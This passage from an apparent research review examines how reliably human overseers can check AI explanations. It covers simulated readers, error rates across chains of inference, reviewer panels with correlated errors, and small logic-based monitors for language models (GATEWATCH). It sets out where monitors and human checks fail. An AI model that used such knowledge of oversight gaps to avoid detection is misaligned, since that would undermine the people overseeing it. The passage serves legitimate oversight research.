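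In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) found that these simulated readers can do well without using the explanation. The systems being explained classified short texts, for example by guessing someone's profession from a biography. On several sets of texts, the simulated readers scored above 70% when they saw only a description of the task and the names of the possible answers.

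The researchers chose the texts so that the system being explained was wrong about half of them, so a simulator that always gave the true answer would have scored 50%. To reach 70%, the simulator had to match at least 40% of the system's mistakes, presumably because the same texts misled both.

Adding explanations made little difference to three of the four simulators, and the pattern reversed for the fourth. The content of the explanation also seemed to matter little. Two methods both scored 71.2% for a system that distinguished dentists, physicians and surgeons, although one described the concept for "dentist" with words such as "teeth" and "dentistry" and the other with "scholarship" and "professor".

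Evaluators can replace the names of the answers with labels such as "Class 0" so that the simulator can't simply do the task itself, but an explanation can then score well by revealing what the labels mean. Poché and colleagues tested an explanation that did only this, in effect identifying Class 0 as "surgeon". It scored higher than every real explanation method, although it contained no information about how the system made decisions.

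A high automated score is therefore weak evidence that an explanation is useful. It should be compared with at least two other scores, one obtained with no explanation and one with an explanation that only reveals the labels. Poché and colleagues also recommend using several simulators, more cases that the explained system gets wrong, and unfamiliar tasks. They tested fairly small models without step-by-step reasoning, so larger models may use explanations better, though they may also do the task better without them.

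The same shortcut could affect a test of the bank's rules, because a language model can use general knowledge of lending to predict many of the decisions without reading the rules. Lage and colleagues avoided this problem in tests with people by asking about the diets of aliens, and researchers could do the same with simulators.

Even a simulator that reads the explanation may be a poor substitute for a person. In Hong and Roth's study, GPT-4's explanations improved AI judges' predictions far more than they improved people's predictions. An ordinary program can work out every output of a set of formal rules without a mistake, but that isn't evidence that an overseer could. Rawshan and colleagues built a more realistic simulated reader that forgets, but they had to test hundreds of people to build it.

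## How large an explanation can an overseer be relied on to check?

None of the experiments on people found the size at which checking stops being reliable. Their results support a rough estimate only with extra assumptions, some of which are shaky.

### Ten inferences in a row

Suppose an overseer must make n inferences and gets each one right with probability p. If the errors are independent, the chance of getting them all right is pⁿ. The error model of Vinter and colleagues gives p = 0.956 for an expert who applies modus tollens to a realistic rule. The chance that the expert gets ten such inferences right is 0.956¹⁰, or about 0.64, so the expert would make at least one mistake in more than a third of ten-step chains.

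The same calculation gives very different results for other readers and inferences (all with realistic content):

| Reader and inference | One | Five | Ten | Twenty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert, modus ponens | 99.5% | 98% | 95% | 90% |
| Novice, modus ponens | 97.1% | 86% | 75% | 56% |
| Expert, modus tollens | 95.6% | 80% | 64% | 41% |
| Novice, modus tollens | 78.6% | 30% | 9% | under 1% |

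If a bank wanted an expert to reason without any mistakes 90% of the time, the expert could work through about 20 steps of modus ponens but only two of modus tollens.

Errors are probably not independent, though, because someone who misunderstands modus tollens will tend to get it wrong every time. At one extreme, 4.4% of experts always fail and the rest never do, so 95.6% get all ten inferences right. At the other, no expert makes more than one mistake in a chain, so 44% make one and 56% get all ten right. The true share could be anywhere between 56% and 95.6%, and misunderstandings that affect several inferences push it up.

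The inferences in a real chain also differ in difficulty. With five steps of modus ponens and five of modus tollens, the expert's chance rises to 78%, though nested rules might lower it. A mistake doesn't always change the final answer, because it may concern a rule that turns out not to apply, or a second mistake may cancel it. This may partly explain why participants in Booth and colleagues' study got 93% of their answers right even though the explanations often had several parts.

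Rereading helps if it repairs some of the mistakes. If it repairs a share r of them, the probability for each inference becomes

p′ = p + r(1 − p)

*Cognitive reflection is a distinct and measurable trait* gives one indication of r. People answered eight questions designed to suggest a wrong answer, and got 2.7 right on average. After learning which answers were wrong, they tried again and got 3.9 right, repairing about 23% of their mistakes. At that rate, the expert's chance of ten correct inferences rises from 64% to 71%. Repairing half of the mistakes would raise it to 80%. An expert's slips may be easier to repair than wrong answers to trick questions, but overseers don't usually know which of their steps are wrong, and they may not recheck those steps carefully. In *Response generation, not response execution, influences feelings of rightness in reasoning*, people spent less time rethinking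 an answer if it had felt right at first.

A pause may prevent later mistakes, but it won't correct earlier ones unless the overseer rechecks them. Suppose tiredness cuts the expert's accuracy on the last five of ten inferences from 95.6% to 93% (an invented figure). The chance of getting all ten right then drops from 64% to 56%, and a pause that kept the expert fresh would prevent that drop.

### How much is an approval worth?

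In an example with invented rates, a reviewer approves or rejects whole explanations. Of 1,000 explanations, 50 are faulty. The reviewer rejects 40% of the faulty ones and approves 80% of the sound ones.

| | Faulty | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 30 | 760 | 790 |
| Rejected | 20 | 190 | 210 |

The review lowers the share of faulty explanations from 5% of all those submitted to 3.8% of those approved. The reviewer rejects 190 sound explanations along with 20 faulty ones, and someone then has to separate the two.

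A reviewer's approval multiplies the odds that an explanation is faulty by the share of faulty explanations the reviewer approves divided by the share of sound ones. Here that ratio is 0.6/0.8, or 0.75, so approval lowers the odds of a fault by a quarter. If the reviewer approved the same share of both, the bank would learn nothing from the review.

The invented rates are not especially pessimistic. People in the first capture-the-flag experiment correctly judged fewer than about 40% of the invalid specifications. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos. Some of the ratings contained planted errors, and the experts caught 44% of these errors while raising false alarms on 10% of the correct ratings. At those rates, 3.2% of the approved explanations would be faulty. The experts caught 55% of the four-point errors but only 29% of the two-point errors, so a bank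 whose faults are mostly subtle should expect its overseers to catch less than 44% of them.

### Would three reviewers do better?

If three reviewers have the same invented rates and their errors are independent, the result depends on how the bank combines their verdicts.

| Arrangement | Faulty ones approved | Sound ones rejected | Faults among approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 30 of 50 | 190 of 950 | 3.8% |
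| Three, majority decides | 32 of 50 | 99 of 950 | 3.7% |
| Three, any one can reject | 11 of 50 | 464 of 950 | 2.2% |

A majority vote lets through slightly more faults than a single reviewer, because each reviewer misses most faults and so the majority usually does too. Letting any single reviewer reject an explanation catches far more faults, but also rejects almost half of the sound explanations.

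Shared errors remove most of this gain. Suppose none of the reviewers can see 25 of the faults, perhaps because they all ignore brackets, and each catches 80% of the other 25. Each reviewer still catches 40% overall, but three reviewers who can each veto an explanation miss 25 faults instead of 11. The two extra reviewers therefore catch only about five more faults than one reviewer would alone. If their false alarms are still independent, the three also reject 464 sound explanations, and 4.9% of what they approve is faulty, which is worse than with one reviewer and hardly better than with no review.

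Hospitals have experience with this problem because nurses often check medicines in pairs. In *Oncology nurses‘ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications*, nearly half of the nurses agreed that two colleagues sometimes make the same error during a double-check, and 18% said the check gives a false sense of safety. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a research review, cites observations in which nurses did more than 90% of the required double-checks, but only about 1% were fully independent. In most of the others, the first nurse's information or behaviour influenced the second, and these checks did not significantly reduce medication errors. The review recommends that the second nurse work from the original order before looking at the first nurse's check. A bank could likewise hide the first overseer's verdict from the second.

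Hiding the verdict won't help if both overseers learned the same mistake. In *Tool and Trainer?*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments in which 576 medical novices learned to diagnose lung cancer from scans. Novices who had AI help during training became more accurate individually. But they shared more errors than novices who had AI help only while making diagnoses, which limited the benefit of pooling their judgments. Training overseers on the same course might have a similar effect.

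*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) uses a formula for what a panel is worth. If k reviewers' errors have an average correlation of ρ, the panel is equivalent to

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent reviewers. The paper's nine judges were language models with ρ = 0.391, which makes them worth about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, where independent errors would produce less than one such item. Three reviewers with the same correlation would be worth 1.7. The correlation for people reading rules could be higher or lower.

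### How long would it take?

The measurements by Lage and colleagues allow a rough formula for the time in seconds:

T = B + 1.1(L − 2) + 6K + Q

L is the number of lines and K is the number of concepts added to the simplest version. B is the time needed to simulate a simple two-line rule set. Lage and colleagues measured times relative to each person's average, so their results don't give a value for B. The table uses 30 seconds, close to the average of 32.5 seconds per question in Booth and colleagues' study. Q is the extra time for a question harder than simulation. In the experiments on length, this was 4 to 11 seconds for verification and 14 to 21 seconds for counterfactual questions.

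| Rule set | Simulation | Counterfactual question | Within the tested range? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 lines | 39 s | 53–60 s | Yes |
| 10 lines, 4 added concepts | 63 s | 77–84 s | Each separately, but not together |
| 50 lines, 4 added concepts | 107 s | 121–128 s | No |
| 200 lines, 19 added concepts | about 6 min | about 6 min | No, far outside it |

The last two rows assume that every line and concept keeps adding the same amount of time, which nobody has tested.

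The formula doesn't work for validation, which requires reading every line. If comparing one rule with a policy takes ten seconds (another invented figure), 50 rules take about eight minutes. Checking for conflicts between rules is much slower and should be left to a solver, because n rules make n(n − 1)/2 pairs. At ten seconds a pair, ten rules take 7.5 minutes and 50 rules take 3.4 hours.

### How large are the explanations produced now?

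Some current methods produce small trees. *Learning Sparse Decision Trees via Transformer Variational Auto-Encoders* (2026) compares methods for learning accurate trees with few leaves, and limits one of the best to trees with five levels of questions, which can have up to 32 leaves. Simulating such a tree takes at most five questions, which is within the range Piltaver and colleagues tested, but validating it could mean reading all 32 leaves, and the largest tree they tested had 11.

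A larger tree may contain unnecessary questions, but it is hard to be sure of finding them all. According to *Compressing Collections of Trees with Decision Equivalence* (2026), finding the smallest tree that makes exactly the same decisions is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for every tree. Solvers can find the smallest version of small trees.

Trees can now handle free text as well. *ACT* (Grari, Arni and colleagues, 2025) builds shallow trees in which each branching point is a question in ordinary language, such as whether a patient reports a particular symptom, and a language model reads the text to answer it. The path to a decision is short, but the overseer also has to check the model's answer to each question along the way.

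Minimal sufficient reasons can be long. Suppose the bank used a points system instead of rules, with 3 points for high income, 3 for no recent default, 2 for long employment and 1 for a guarantor, and approved anyone with at least 5. For an applicant with all four, two facts, high income and no recent default, are enough to guarantee approval. But if the system gave one point for each of 60 facts and required 30 points, every minimal sufficient reason for an approval would list 30 facts.

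Fernandes and Rocha (2026), in *Concisely Explaining the Doubt*, calculated the smallest sufficient reasons for systems that add up weighted facts in this way. Their systems could also decline to decide when the score was close to the borderline. For an ordinary decision, the method ranks the facts by how much each one improves the worst possible score, then adds them in that order until the remaining facts could not change the outcome. The table gives the average sizes of these reasons for five of the ten datasets, alongside results from Anchors, a popular method that estimates from samples which conditions matter.

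| Data | Facts per case | Smallest reason for a decision | Smallest reason for not deciding | Anchors, for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 30 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| Pima Indians (diabetes) | 8 | 4.2 | 8.0 | 2.5 |
| Credit card | 29 | 15.8 | 17.3 | 0.2 |
| Spam | 57 | 28.2 | 44.0 | 1.2 |
| Handwritten digits | 784 | 253 | 533 | 0.2 |

Reasons for not deciding were longer than reasons for deciding in seven of the ten datasets, because they have to rule out both a yes and a no. A system would normally pass these undecided cases to a person, so the overseer tends to get longer explanations for the hardest cases.

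Anchors produces much shorter explanations, but without any guarantee. It looks for a rule that is right at least 95% of the time. If nearly every case in the data has the same answer, a rule with no conditions can meet that standard, which is why the average explanation length for the credit card data was only 0.2.

Koriche and Bounia measured how much of a model's overall behavior a few facts can explain. For a neural network trained on credit data, the three facts that best explained its decisions were the status of the applicant's checking account, the length of the loan and the applicant's savings. Two random applicants who match on all three still get different decisions 24.7% of the time. Matching on the best five facts lowers this to 21.7%. So an overseer who predicted the network's most common decision for each combination of the three facts would be wrong between 14% and 25% of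 the time. These figures assume that facts about applicants vary independently, which is unrealistic.

### Four features and a few gates

The smallest of these explanations come from *GATEWATCH* (Spanioli and David, 2026), which builds monitors for language models out of simple logic. It starts with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that turns the numbers inside a language model into thousands of features, many with short descriptions. A monitor combines a few of these features using "and", "or", "not" and "exactly one of". In the paper's illustration, a message counts as spam if an offer appears anywhere in it and its last word does not address a person, so "Get your free prize" is spam and "Thanks, John" is not.

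Across 24 tasks, the monitors used an average of 3.8 features and 3.5 logic gates (connectives that each combine two inputs). They were right 80.5% of the time on average, compared with 81.7% for a classifier that could use about 16,000 features. By contrast, when Spanioli and David converted trained classifiers into circuits without pruning them, the circuits had 6,157 gates on average.

The comparison somewhat favours the small monitors, because they could use every layer of the language model and every word of the text, while the large classifier used one layer at the last word. When restricted to the same input, the small monitors were 7.6 percentage points less accurate than the large classifier. They also did worse on tasks that depend on how sentences relate to each other, such as recognising a paraphrase.

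Four yes-or-no features make only 16 combinations, the same as the number of kinds of applicant in the bank example, so an overseer could check the logic completely. The feature labels are a bigger problem, because a language model wrote them and Spanioli and David acknowledge that some are vague or wrong. If the feature labelled "offer" also responds to job offers, an overseer who understands the formula perfectly will still misjudge what the monitor does. Spanioli and David have not tested whether practitioners can understand and use the rules, and they tested the monitors on fixed datasets, not on AI agents at work.

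### Can an explanation be both short and completely faithful?

Two recent theoretical papers argue that it often can't. Both rely on Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given result.

*The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) proves a formal version of Rudin's argument that a separate explanation has to be wrong somewhere. Any explanation simpler than the model must differ from it on some input, because an explanation that matched the model on every input would be a program for the model shorter than the shortest one.

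Most possible loan policies have no short description. With 16 kinds of applicant, there are 2¹⁶, or 65,536, possible policies but only 2,047 programs of ten bits or fewer, so at most about 3% of the policies have a description that short. But banks don't choose policies at random, and the ones they choose are likely to be among the simpler ones. A neural network with millions of weights may also follow a simple rule, in which case a short and perfect explanation exists. There is no general way to calculate Kolmogorov complexity, so overseers can't rely on it to find out whether a network follows such a rule.

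Rao also studies models whose output changes only gradually as the inputs change. Explanations of these models grow exponentially more complex as the number of inputs increases. Dividing each input into ten ranges gives 1,000 combinations for three inputs and ten billion for ten. An explanation that covers only cases similar to one applicant can be far simpler, but it leaves the rest of the model unexplained.

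Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, prove an inequality that also takes the system's performance into account. Leaving out some small terms, it is

expected log perplexity + length of explanation ≥ expected complexity of the output

Perplexity measures how badly the system predicts the right output, and the complexity is that of the task, which is to produce the right output from the input. If the task is complex and the system performs well, the explanation has to be long. The proof requires the explanation to be completely faithful, meaning that a program could work out the system's output probabilities for any input from the explanation alone. It also assumes that an explanation must be short for people to understand it, though being short doesn't guarantee that they will.

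Suzuki and Wang conclude that AI governance should assume explanations are always incomplete. This seems right for systems that write long texts or create images, but it is too strong for simple decisions. A loan approval is a yes or no, which is one bit, so the right-hand side of the inequality is tiny, and the inequality does not rule out short rules that are completely faithful. Neither paper rules out a faithful answer to a narrow question, such as whether a system ever approves anyone with a recent default.

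### Limits for each task

The limits below are for a careful overseer who has passed a practice test, has enough time and works without a solver.

| Task | Likely limit | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Simulating or verifying one decision | 10 lines, or 7 questions down a tree; perhaps 50 lines | Fairly high up to 10 lines, low beyond |
| Answering a counterfactual question | 10 lines, with perhaps one answer in five wrong | Moderate |
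| Reasoning backwards from decisions to facts | 2 steps for an expert, to be flawless 90% of the time | Low |
| Judging how conditions interact | 3 factors, perhaps 4 | Moderate |
| Validating a rule by listing every case | 4 yes-or-no facts (16 cases) | Low, because it is untested |
| Validating a rule without listing every case | Unreliable at 17 symbols, the smallest size tested | Fairly high for people new to the task |
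| Judging from the text alone whether rules match a model | No length is short enough | High |

Listing every case works better than the calculation for chains of inferences might suggest. Suppose an overseer judges each of 16 cases correctly 95% of the time, and one case is faulty. The overseer has only a 5% chance of missing the faulty case, because a mistake about another case doesn't hide it. The overseer also has a 54% chance of wrongly flagging at least one of the 15 sound cases, but a second look will often correct the mistake. The method fails if the overseer misreads the rule in the same way every time.

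By these limits, an overseer could validate the logic of a typical monitor built by Spanioli and David, but not its labels. A tree with five levels is small enough for checking single decisions but probably too large to validate by eye. If a sufficient reason has 28 facts, comparing each one with the file is tedious but manageable, while working out why they guarantee the decision should be left to a computer.
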